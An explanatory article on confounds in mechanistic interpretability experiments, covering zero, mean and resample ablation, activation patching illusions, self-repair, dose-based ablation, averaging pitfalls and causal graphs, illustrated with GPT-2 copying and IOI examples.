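# Confounds in interpretability experiments: listing them, drawing causal graphs, and testing analyses on planted ground truth

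## What interpretability experiments measure and what a confound is

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a neural network turns its input into its output by recording and altering the numbers inside it. They usually conclude that a part of the network has a particular function, such as an attention head that copies names or a direction among the internal activations that represents refusal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing whether the description is correct. Testing is difficult because a measurement that fits one description often fits others. A confound is any possible explanation for the measurement other than the description being correct.

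### How a transformer passes information along

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers then add to these vectors one after another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its output back in, while the stream itself does no processing.

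Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. At position i, a head adds this to the stream:

h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, and A_ij is the share of its attention that the head gives to position j. The matrices W_V and W_O, learned in training, determine what the head reads from position j and what it writes. Each layer also has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and these scores determine the probabilities.

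The outputs of the attention heads in a layer are added together, so a researcher can treat each head as a separate component. The researcher can record a component's activation, meaning the numbers it outputs on a given input, or overwrite the activation and run the rest of the network. But all later components take their input from the same residual stream, so overwriting the activation of a head in the first layer changes their inputs too.

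### A head that copies the fourth word

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Each prompt was a four-word sequence followed by its first three words, as in "river stone lamp cloud . river stone lamp". The correct next word here is "cloud", and GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of such prompts right. Suppose a researcher claims that one head, H, copies the fourth word of the sequence.

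A known mechanism would do this. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token, "lamp", to the position of "cloud". At the second "lamp", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to the position with this information and raises the logit of the token there. This takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the positions of "cloud" and the second "lamp" initially share no information.

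Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated, and its output raises that token's logit. A head can meet this definition and still have little effect on GPT-2's answer if other heads do the same thing.

### Four kinds of experiment

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. For example, a researcher might train a probe to predict the fourth word from H's output at the last position. If the probe succeeds, that output contains information about the fourth word.

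Ablation means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and measuring how much worse the output gets. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell.

In activation patching the replacement comes from a second input chosen for the purpose. A researcher could run the prompt about the cloud while inserting the activation that H has on "river stone lamp piano . river stone lamp". If the model now leans towards "piano", then H was passing on which word came fourth. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give one formula for the effect that ablation and patching both measure:

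IE = m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2))

The metric m could be the log-probability of "cloud", x is the prompt, z1 is the component's activation without intervention, and do(z = z2) means the experimenter set that activation to z2.

In circuit discovery, researchers apply such interventions to many components and connections and keep a subset, called the circuit, that appears to carry out the behaviour. They then score its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output when they replace everything outside it.

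These experiments can identify different heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks GPT-2's heads by how strongly they attend, on repeated random tokens, to the position an induction head should attend to. Its top five are L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10 (L is the layer and H the head, both counted from zero). The five heads whose ablation does the most damage in Huang's study are L0H0, L0H7, L1H3, L11H0 and L0H10, so the lists share no heads. The lists do not strictly contradict each other, because Huang's prompts used English words instead of random tokens. But four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, where zeroing a head changes the input to almost the whole network, and Huang concedes that part of the effect may be generic disruption.

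### Confounder and confound

Epidemiologists call it confounding when a supposed cause and an outcome share a cause. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives the example of carrying a cigarette lighter, which is associated with a higher risk of stroke because smokers are more likely to carry lighters and smoking raises the risk of stroke.

The copying head, H, can have a confounder in this strict sense. Suppose a researcher only observes H and finds that GPT-2 gives "cloud" a higher probability on prompts where H attends to "cloud" more strongly. An earlier head, P, could produce this pattern even if H contributes nothing to the answer. P writes a signal at the position of "cloud", and H attends to that position, as does another head, G, which does the copying. When the signal is strong, H's attention and the probability of "cloud"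 both rise, so P is their common cause. Overwriting H's activation removes this confounding because the experimenter, rather than P, then determines H's output.

"Common cause" is a shorthand. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, report that causal inference has a clear definition of confounding and no agreed definition of a confounder. Given a set of background variables S, there is no confounding when

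Y_a ⊥ A | S

A set of variables S removes the confounding if, among cases with the same values of S, the value the cause A took is independent of what the outcome Y would have been had someone set A to a. VanderWeele and Shpitser propose counting a variable that precedes the cause as a confounder if it belongs to some set that removes the confounding and would stop doing so if any member were dropped. An older rule counted any prior variable associated with both cause and outcome as a confounder, but adjusting for some such variables introduces bias where there was none.

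Now suppose the researcher zeroes H's activation and the probability of "cloud" falls. The researcher set H's value, so H and the output have no common cause inside the network. The result can still mislead. As Huang points out, GPT-2's heads never produced an all-zero output in training, and part of the fall may come from how later layers respond to an abnormal input. That is a confound in the wide sense. Olsson and colleagues used the word this way when they warned that "subtle confounds" were possible in their own evidence, which was mainly correlational for large models.

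Neuroscientists, who train classifiers on brain recordings much as interpretability researchers train probes on activations, use the word "confound" just as broadly. *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code* examines studies that decoded a person's location from brain scans. One of them had identical images in its training and test data, which alone could let the classifier succeed even if the brain region had no code for place. A probe for the fourth word has the same weakness if the same four-word sequences appear in its training and test prompts. A more sophisticated analysis does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Confounds in the Data*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2022) rejected the high accuracies that another team had reported for decoding EEG recordings, because that team's new model and methods did not fix a known flaw in the data.

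### Saying what the experiment should estimate

Some disputes about a component start with a question that could mean several things. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it perfectly. "Does H matter for copying?" is too vague to be an estimand, but "the average fall in the log-probability of w4, over prompts of Huang's form, when we replace H's output with zero" is precise enough.

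Small changes in procedure can change the estimand without anyone noticing. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of heads that respond to repeated names, replaces a head's activation with a mean in two analyses. In one, the mean comes from the prompts being evaluated, so the result shows how much the model depends on what the head computes for each particular prompt. In the other, the mean comes from separate prompts without repetition. Both operations are called mean replacement, but they measure different quantities.

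A well-stated estimand may still not be identifiable. An estimand is identifiable if the available kind of evidence could single out one answer, given unlimited data. Records of H's attention and GPT-2's output fit "H copies the word" and "G copies it while H contributes nothing" equally well. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a group of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Another million prompts would narrow the error bars but leave both hypotheses in the class. An intervention on H could distinguish them.

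### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not establish claims on the next. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal, which is when a chat model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses refusal. In the table, h stands for the activations at some layer and y for whether the model refuses.

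| Rung | Question | Claim the evidence licenses | Claim it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? p(y \| h) ≠ p(y) | One can decode refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal in this layer |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations to h′ change how often the model refuses? p(y \| do(h := h′)) | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
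| Counterfactual | On this prompt x0, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? y_{h←h′}(x0) | In this one run, the change would have produced a refusal | The same change works on other prompts |

On the first rung, the problem is confounding in the strict sense. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations under study and the refusal, and a probe would be just as accurate in that case. For example, one head in *Copying Before Suppression* gives 0.934 of its attention, from the end of the prompt, to the second mention of a repeated name. A researcher who looked only at attention might well conclude that the head copies the name, but its output points against the name, with a projection of −6.220 onto the direction that would raise the name's logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024)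 lists such copy-suppression heads as a known type and notes that they improve a model's calibration by preventing naive repetition.

An intervention supports a stronger conclusion. If patching H changes the answer from "cloud" to "piano", then changing H is sufficient, on average over the tested prompts, to change the answer. This does not show that H is necessary or that it is the only route to the answer. Several heads in GPT-2 have the attention pattern of an induction head, and the *Primer* reports redundancy in the connections between such heads and the earlier heads that feed into them. A small effect from ablating H is therefore weak evidence that H does no copying, since another head may do the same copying.

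The third rung, counterfactuals, is more contentious. Pearl's method is to infer the background conditions that produced the observed run, make the change, and compute the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that standard patching makes the change but lacks the structural model that the other steps require. One can dispute this for a transformer, because the prompt and the weights fully determine the logits. Rerunning the prompt about the cloud with H zeroed therefore yields the logits the model would have produced on that prompt had H been zero. The objection holds when the claim names a concept. Whether "Had the model not recognised the request as harmful, it would have complied" is true depends on which change of activations counts as not recognising harm, and on what else would have changed with it. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching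 and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

Huang ranks claims on a finer scale, from lowest to highest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. Huang's ablations establish an intervention effect, but "H copies the fourth word" is a claim about mechanistic role, two levels higher.

Published papers also often word a claim so that a reader could take it for a higher rung than the method reached. Joshi and colleagues had language models, under human oversight, classify claims from 50 interpretability papers. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded this way (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The typical case was a patching result presented as "the circuit". The figure falls to 47.0% if merely conventional phrases are counted as harmless. The models agreed only moderately about which rung a claim belonged on. The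 study also measures only wording, so it gives no reason to think that half the findings are wrong.

### Why an experiment on a natural model cannot check itself

Nobody knows the true circuit of a natural model, meaning one that learned from ordinary text by ordinary training. Researchers can see every connection and weight in the network's computation graph, and Mueller and colleagues note that this whole graph can be treated as the causal graph from input to output. But it is too large for a person to interpret. "H copies the fourth word" belongs to a much smaller graph that a researcher proposes, and nothing in the weights shows that one small graph is the correct one. The theory of causal abstraction deals with when a small graph is a fair summary of a large one.

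When attention scores pick out L5H1 and ablation picks out L0H0, there is no known correct answer to check them against. Agreement between methods would give only limited reassurance, because they can share a confound. In Huang's prompts, the fourth word always comes just before the full stop. A head that attended to whatever precedes a full stop and copied it could score well on attention, ablation and patching without responding to the repetition at all. New prompts would expose that head, but only if someone thought to vary the full stop. To learn how often an analysis identifies the wrong head because of a confound nobody has thought of, researchers have to run it on networks in which they planted the circuit themselves, either by compiling a program into weights or by constraining ordinary training.

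## Listing the possible confounds

A researcher can find many confounds before running an experiment by going through each planned stage, from the prompts to the written conclusion, and asking what else could produce the same result if the claim were false. The claim here is still that head H copies the fourth word in prompts such as "river stone lamp cloud . river stone lamp".

### From the prompts to the written claim

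Huang's prompts all have the same layout, so many rules lead to "cloud". If every word is one token, a head could attend to the fourth token of the prompt whatever it contains, to the token four places back, or to the token before the full stop. A head that suppresses repeated words would also favour "cloud" without copying anything, because by the end of the prompt "river", "stone" and "lamp" have each appeared twice and "cloud" only once. Ending the repetition one word early separates most of these rules from copying. After "river stone lamp cloud . river stone", copying gives "lamp", the fourth-token and full-stop rules still give "cloud", and suppressing repeated words favours "lamp" and "cloud" equally. Testing the four-places-back rule requires adding words between the sequence and its repetition, because that rule now gives "lamp" too. Researchers also often drop the prompts that the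 model gets wrong, which can itself create associations, as a causal graph shows.

The next stage is the choice of component. H is usually the highest-scoring of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and because the scores are noisy, its score is probably an overestimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) similarly warns that estimates assuming a fixed sample can mislead in automated circuit discovery, which often scans many candidates and refines its hypotheses along the way.

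A single head may also be the wrong unit to test. Much of the evidence comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task where a model must complete a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to" with "Mary". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tried to patch in information about which name came first. Patching a direction within any one head of layer 8 changed GPT-2's answer as predicted on 0% of prompts, compared with about 48% for a direction in the combined output of that layer's heads. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

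Metrics can also make a small effect look large. Wu and colleagues describe a model whose probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 after an intervention. This halves the log-odds between the right and wrong names, but the model's answer stays the same.

Then the researcher decides what to report. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) has a checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit, which includes held-out data, null baselines, and stability across random seeds and pruning ties. A toy explanation of the IOI circuit met most of the criteria but had no evidence on multiple initialisations or on ties. Ties matter when an algorithm removes components one at a time. If H and G can each do the copying alone, the algorithm can drop either, and an arbitrary detail of the code determines which head is reported. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic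 Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes that researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data, which would limit their freedom to choose what to report after seeing the results.

The last stage is wording the claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) criticizes papers that use a good faithfulness score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. It recommends that researchers list those assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

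The table applies the list to H.

| Stage | What else could produce the result | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: word frequency | GPT-2 favours "cloud" because it is a common word | "cloud" scores well even when the first sequence lacks it | Put every word in the fourth place equally often |
| Prompts: position | H attends to the fourth token, whatever it is | H still attends to the fourth token when filler words come first | Begin prompts with a varying number of filler words |
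| Prompts: length | H attends to the token four places back | H misses "cloud" when extra words separate the two sequences | Vary the gap between the sequence and its repetition |
| Prompts: correlated features | H responds to the full stop, or suppresses repeated words | H still raises "cloud" when the repetition stops after "stone" | Move the full stop and end the repetition early |
| Component | H came top partly by chance | The effect shrinks on new prompts | Choose H on one set of prompts and measure it on another |
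| Component | Several heads share the copying | Patching a group changes the answer, patching one head does not | Patch groups of heads as well as single heads |
| Intervention | Later layers react to an abnormal value, or compensate for the loss | The effect changes with the replacement value, or other heads contribute more | Change H's output in steps and measure the other heads at each step |
| Metric | The intervention makes GPT-2 worse at everything | The score falls as much on unrelated text | Add the logit difference between "cloud" and "piano", and count changed answers |
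| Averaging | A few prompts carry the effect, or prompts react in opposite ways | Scores have a wide or two-humped spread | Plot every prompt |
| Reporting | The researcher tried several settings and kept the best | Other reasonable settings give other heads | Fix the settings in advance and report every run |
| Written claim | H affects the answer by some route other than copying | No experiment separates copying from the other routes | State the assumption that links the effect to copying, and test it |

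Better prompts remove the confounds in the first four rows. Intervention confounds are harder to remove because the intervention itself creates them.

### What each kind of ablation removes

An ablation needs a replacement value, and the choice affects what the experiment measures. Suppose that H's output on Huang's prompts is the sum of a constant part and a part that depends on the fourth word:

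h = c + s(w4)

The constant part c might carry the information that a list is repeating, which later layers would need for any answer. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation, with the mean taken over prompts of the same form, removes s and leaves c if s averages to zero. Resample ablation, a form of activation patching, substitutes the activation from another prompt. It leaves c and replaces s("cloud") with, say, s("piano"), so it removes evidence for the right word and adds evidence for a particular wrong one.

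If zeroing H does a lot of damage and mean ablation does little, H probably matters for something common to all the prompts, not for which word came fourth. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, likewise describe mean and resample ablation as deleting what varies across prompts while preserving what is constant. They add that both keep activations closer to their usual range than zeroing does.

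The replacement value is only one of six choices they identify. A researcher also has to decide:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons;
- whether to replace a component's whole output, or only what one later component receives from it (an edge);
- at which token positions to intervene;
- whether to damage a normal run or restore a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

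Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices throughout.

They then rescored the best-known circuit in the field, which Wang and colleagues had published in 2023 for IOI in GPT-2 small. Its faithfulness score was the percentage of the full model's preference for the right name that the circuit retained on its own:

faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's logit for the right name − circuit's logit for the wrong name) / (the same difference in the full model)

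Wang and colleagues specified the circuit as a set of edges but tested it by replacing the whole outputs of heads outside it with means, and they reported a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the edges outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the complete model's did. Resampling gave lower scores than using means, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Intervening at every token position also lowered the scores. Scores were higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first, and they rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

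A circuit's score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 89%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit by dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging.

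A tiny transformer whose true algorithm is known suggests that no choice of ablation method is simply correct. Its designers compiled a program into its weights that outputs, at each position, the proportion of previous characters that are "x". The network uses one edge, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, only for each token's position. Position does not vary between inputs, so resampling the edge preserves this information, while zeroing destroys it. The edge is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

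Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three circuit-discovery algorithms on this network and another like it. The algorithms seemed to fall short because they relied on resampling, while the "true" circuits were defined by zeroing. When Miller and colleagues used circuits defined by resampling and made all three algorithms work on edges, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that circuits typically explain 60–80% of behavioural variance and are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once. These percentages are hard to compare unless each is reported with the ablation used to measure it.

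### Self-repair

The rest of the network can compensate for an ablation, which hides the effect of the ablated component. Researchers call this self-repair. Suppose H adds 2.0 to the logit of "cloud", and a later head, G, adds an extra 1.5 when H is ablated. Ablating H then lowers the logit by only 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using the full training distribution rather than the narrow tasks of earlier work. Self-repair appeared across the models, but it did not fully restore the head's contribution, and it varied a lot between prompts. On some prompts it overcorrected. If that happened with H, which copies "cloud", ablating H would make "cloud" more likely.

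Rushing and Nanda found two mechanisms. The first is the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the network computes its logits. If removing a head's output makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges whatever remains. The second, which they call anti-erasure, is a sparse set of neurons whose outputs oppose the head's output, but less strongly when the head is removed.

### Ablation as a dose

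In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued that the parts that seem to compensate for an ablated component already oppose it in the normal model, in proportion to the strength of its signal. Removing the signal removes the opposition too, so on this account self-repair is not a reaction to damage. A single ablation measures only one level of the signal, so it cannot distinguish this account from one in which a backup switches on. They therefore varied the level in steps.

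Ahmad and colleagues had four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) judge whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that accounts for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. Call the midpoint between them m and the difference Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The experimenters set the neuron to

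a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value.

At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron or other direction, r, contributes to the verdict. They replaced r's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core they had dosed in the same way, and recorded how far the margin in favour of the right verdict fell. This contribution was close to a straight line in the dose:

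E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part of r's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ_r is the strength and sign of r's response to the core's signal. If γ_r is negative, r is a counterweight, and it opposes the signal less as the signal shrinks. If γ_r is positive, r is a relay that passes the signal on.

Of the 81 downstream directions that the core could reach, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. This is evidence that they respond to the core, but a curved response can also have a non-zero slope. Doses left out of the fit provide better evidence that the response is linear. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a direction's response range, and the out-of-sample R² ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across models. They concede that another smooth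 curve might fit as well, and the response levels off beyond λ = −1.

More direct evidence supports the claim that the opposition exists before any ablation. One neuron in Qwen lowers the verdict margin by 5.7 in the unmodified model and ends up raising it by 8.7 as the dose reverses the core's signal. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling by the final normalisation, one of Rushing and Nanda's two mechanisms, explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues audited.

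The four-model result covers one task, with the verdict read at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues also kept only the statement pairs that a model judged correctly and chose directions whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. The ratio of counterweights to relays could be quite different in other settings, and the shape of the response could also differ for a head that copies words.

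### When zero, mean and resample ablation agree

Agreement among all three ablations does not rule out confounds in general, though common advice is to run all three and trust the effect if they agree. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I5 — Confound Control*, a page on a website for assessing circuit claims, makes the narrower, reasonable claim that if all three do comparable damage, the damage did not come from the mean vector disturbing later components.

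Ahmad and colleagues do not test this advice themselves. Their dose scale makes it possible to work out what the advice should miss, if the law holds. Setting a core neuron to any value v amounts to giving it the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2.5. The replacement values below are invented, but the doses are calculated from the formula.

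| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Dataset mean | 2.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Resample from another true statement | 3.2 | +1.4 | −1.4 |

Only the mean comes close to removing the signal. Zeroing makes the signal five times as large on both statements and also reverses it on the true one. The mean can fail too. For a pair with activations of 2.55 and 2.45, the same mean of 2.4 gives doses of −2 and +2, because the difference between the statements is so small. The three methods can therefore disagree just because they apply different doses, even when there is one simple mechanism and no confound.

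The three methods can also agree on a misleading answer. Suppose the core's signal adds 2.0λ to the verdict margin directly and −1.5λ through counterweights, for a total of 0.5λ. Any method that lowers the dose λ from 1 to about 0 then lowers the margin by about 0.5. All three might do so on average, and 0.5 would be correct if the estimand were the core's total effect. But it would be only a quarter of the core's direct effect, and comparing the methods would not reveal the error. Confounds in the prompts, such as the full stop, would also remain.

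Choosing the dose is more informative. For H, a researcher could pair the prompt about the cloud with the one about the piano, move H's output in steps from its value on the first to its value on the second, and measure G's contribution at each step. If that contribution already counts for or against "cloud" before the intervention and changes steadily with the dose, that favours the account of Ahmad and colleagues. A sudden change would favour a backup that switches on. Moving between the two values also keeps the dose well defined for a whole head. A head's output is a vector, and neither zero nor the mean will usually lie on the line between two particular outputs, so neither corresponds to a single dose.

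### Patching a direction that the network does not use

H's output might hold the fourth word in only one or a few directions, alongside much else. Researchers therefore sometimes patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a direction v of length one, the new activation is

a_new = a + (p′ − p)v

where p and p′ are the projections onto v of the original activation and of the one from the second prompt. If the answer changes as predicted, it is tempting to conclude that the network stores the word along v.

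Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this inference can fail. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x by way of three hidden values:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The input reaches the output only through h3. h1 varies with the input but does not affect the output, while h2 could affect the output but is always zero. We then patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h1 and h2.

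1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the input 5.
2. Their projections onto v are 1/√2 and 5/√2. These differ only because h1 differs.
3. The patch adds (4/√2)v, which is (2, 2, 0), and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The network now gives the answer for 5, although the patch did not change h3. The patch carried the difference in h1, which normally does not affect the output, into h2, where there is normally no signal. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

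They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on IOI, a task that requires information about which name came first. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP to transfer this information between prompts, and tested it on new names and sentence templates. Patching along it cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on later computation. When they removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%.

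A direction in the residual stream did much better. Its effect was 140.7%, meaning that the model on average scored the wrong name above the right one. The effect was still 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the relevant later heads do not read. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and not relying on the change in the answer alone.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because they think these directions reflect how the network really distributes information. They also argue that the test for illusions flags good directions too. In the copying network, h3 is the obvious correct direction, but most of its vector, (0, 0, 1), lies in directions that cancel out in the output. When they keep only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output is 1.8, compared with 5 for the full patch.

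That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a vector of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of exactly 5. Rescaling doesn't fix the test, because the supposedly illusory direction also passes. It has the same remainder, since the output depends on only one direction of the hidden values. The example is too small to show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

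Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. Patching along the MLP direction changed the answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the log-odds by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

The two groups disagree more about what to call the result than about the facts. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, patching worked on about 70% of prompts in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they think this unlikely, partly because they could find equally effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random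 numbers. Anyone who claims that GPT-2 normally stores the fourth word along some direction should at least patch the whole component as well, and explain any large difference between the two results.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose ablating H lowers the log-probability of "cloud" by 1.0 on each of 80 prompts and raises it by 1.5 on each of another 20. H then lowers the probability of the right answer on a fifth of the prompts. The average effect of ablation is a fall of 0.5, which looks like moderate support for the claim that H copies the word, even though no prompt shows a change of that size.

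*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, reports two cases of this kind. In the first, a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a sum of learned directions) seemed important for IOI when the researchers averaged over all prompts, but it was involved only when the repeated name came first. The second concerns steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. On questions about gun rights, the average response moved smoothly in the intended direction as the steering grew stronger, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved the other way.

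Miller and colleagues found a similar spread in the IOI circuit. Its average score was fairly good, but scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Averaging can also hide a real effect when opposite effects cancel out. In the dose example above, zeroing the neuron reverses its signal on true statements and strengthens it on false ones, so the average effect over both could be near zero even if the neuron is crucial.

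According to the note, researchers should report the variance across prompts along with the mean, but be more cautious about searching for a subgroup that explains the variance, because anyone who tries enough subgroups will find one by chance. To avoid this for H, the researcher could choose the splits before looking at the results, for instance by the frequency of the fourth word and the distance between the two sequences, and then check any unexpected split on new prompts.

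## Drawing the causal graph of an experiment

Whether a remedy removes a confound depends on how the confound connects to head H and to GPT-2's answer. A causal graph shows these connections, with a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to each quantity it directly affects. A study of H involves two such graphs.

### The network's wiring and the researcher's graph

The computation graph shows which parts of the network feed into which others, and anyone with the weights can know it exactly. In GPT-2 small, each head can affect every head in later layers through the residual stream, so the graph has 9,504 arrows between heads, not counting MLPs or separate token positions. A head cannot affect another head in its own layer or an earlier one. Nothing at the second "lamp" can affect an activation at the earlier "cloud", because each position attends only to itself and the positions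 before it.

The experiment graph covers the whole study, so it needs nodes for things outside the model's wiring, such as whether the fourth word is common, what the researcher substituted for H's activation, and which prompts they discarded.

| Node | In the copying experiment | What has an arrow into it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt features | The fourth word's frequency and position, the full stop, the gap before the repetition | The researcher's way of writing prompts |
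| Earlier components | Heads and MLPs before H, including P | Prompt features |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, or H's activation on a second prompt | The researcher's choice, and the features of any prompts it came from |
| Head H | H's activation at the last position | Prompt features and earlier components, or the replacement value if there is one |
| Later components | Heads and MLPs after H, and the final normalisation | Prompt features, earlier components and H |
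| Output | The logits | All the components |
| Metric | Whether the answer is right, or the log-probability of "cloud" | The output, and the prompt features that determine which word counts as right |
| Selection | Whether the prompt stays in the analysis | The metric, if the researcher drops wrong answers |

Researchers have to propose this graph themselves, because observational data cannot supply it. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test, however large the sample. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim than drawing one, since a drawn arrow means only that an effect is possible. Experimental control can test such assumptions, and researchers have far more of it over a network than over a patient.

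*CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng et al., 2026) draws a causal graph for medical models that take both an image and text. The paper looks for the attention heads that make a model abandon a correct reading of the image when the text contradicts it. The graph's nodes are the image, the text, the model's parameters, the hidden state h at each layer, the answer Y, and U, which represents unobserved influences such as overlapping wording or an ambiguous image. U affects both h and Y, so the path h ← U → Y can make a head look important even if it has no effect on the answer.

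In a network with fixed weights, the inputs determine every activation, and both wording and ambiguity are properties of the inputs. So U, which Zhu and colleagues describe as noise, mostly represents input features that nobody has labelled yet. A researcher can label some of these features and adjust for them.

### Common causes, mediators and colliders

*Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates three positions a node can have between two others with examples from student life. A heavy courseload raises caffeine consumption and lowers grades, so it is a common cause of both. Finals season brings students to campus, where they buy bubble tea, so the number of students on campus is a mediator between the season and bubble tea sales. Procrastination and test anxiety both affect exam grades, so the grade is a collider, a node that two arrows point to.

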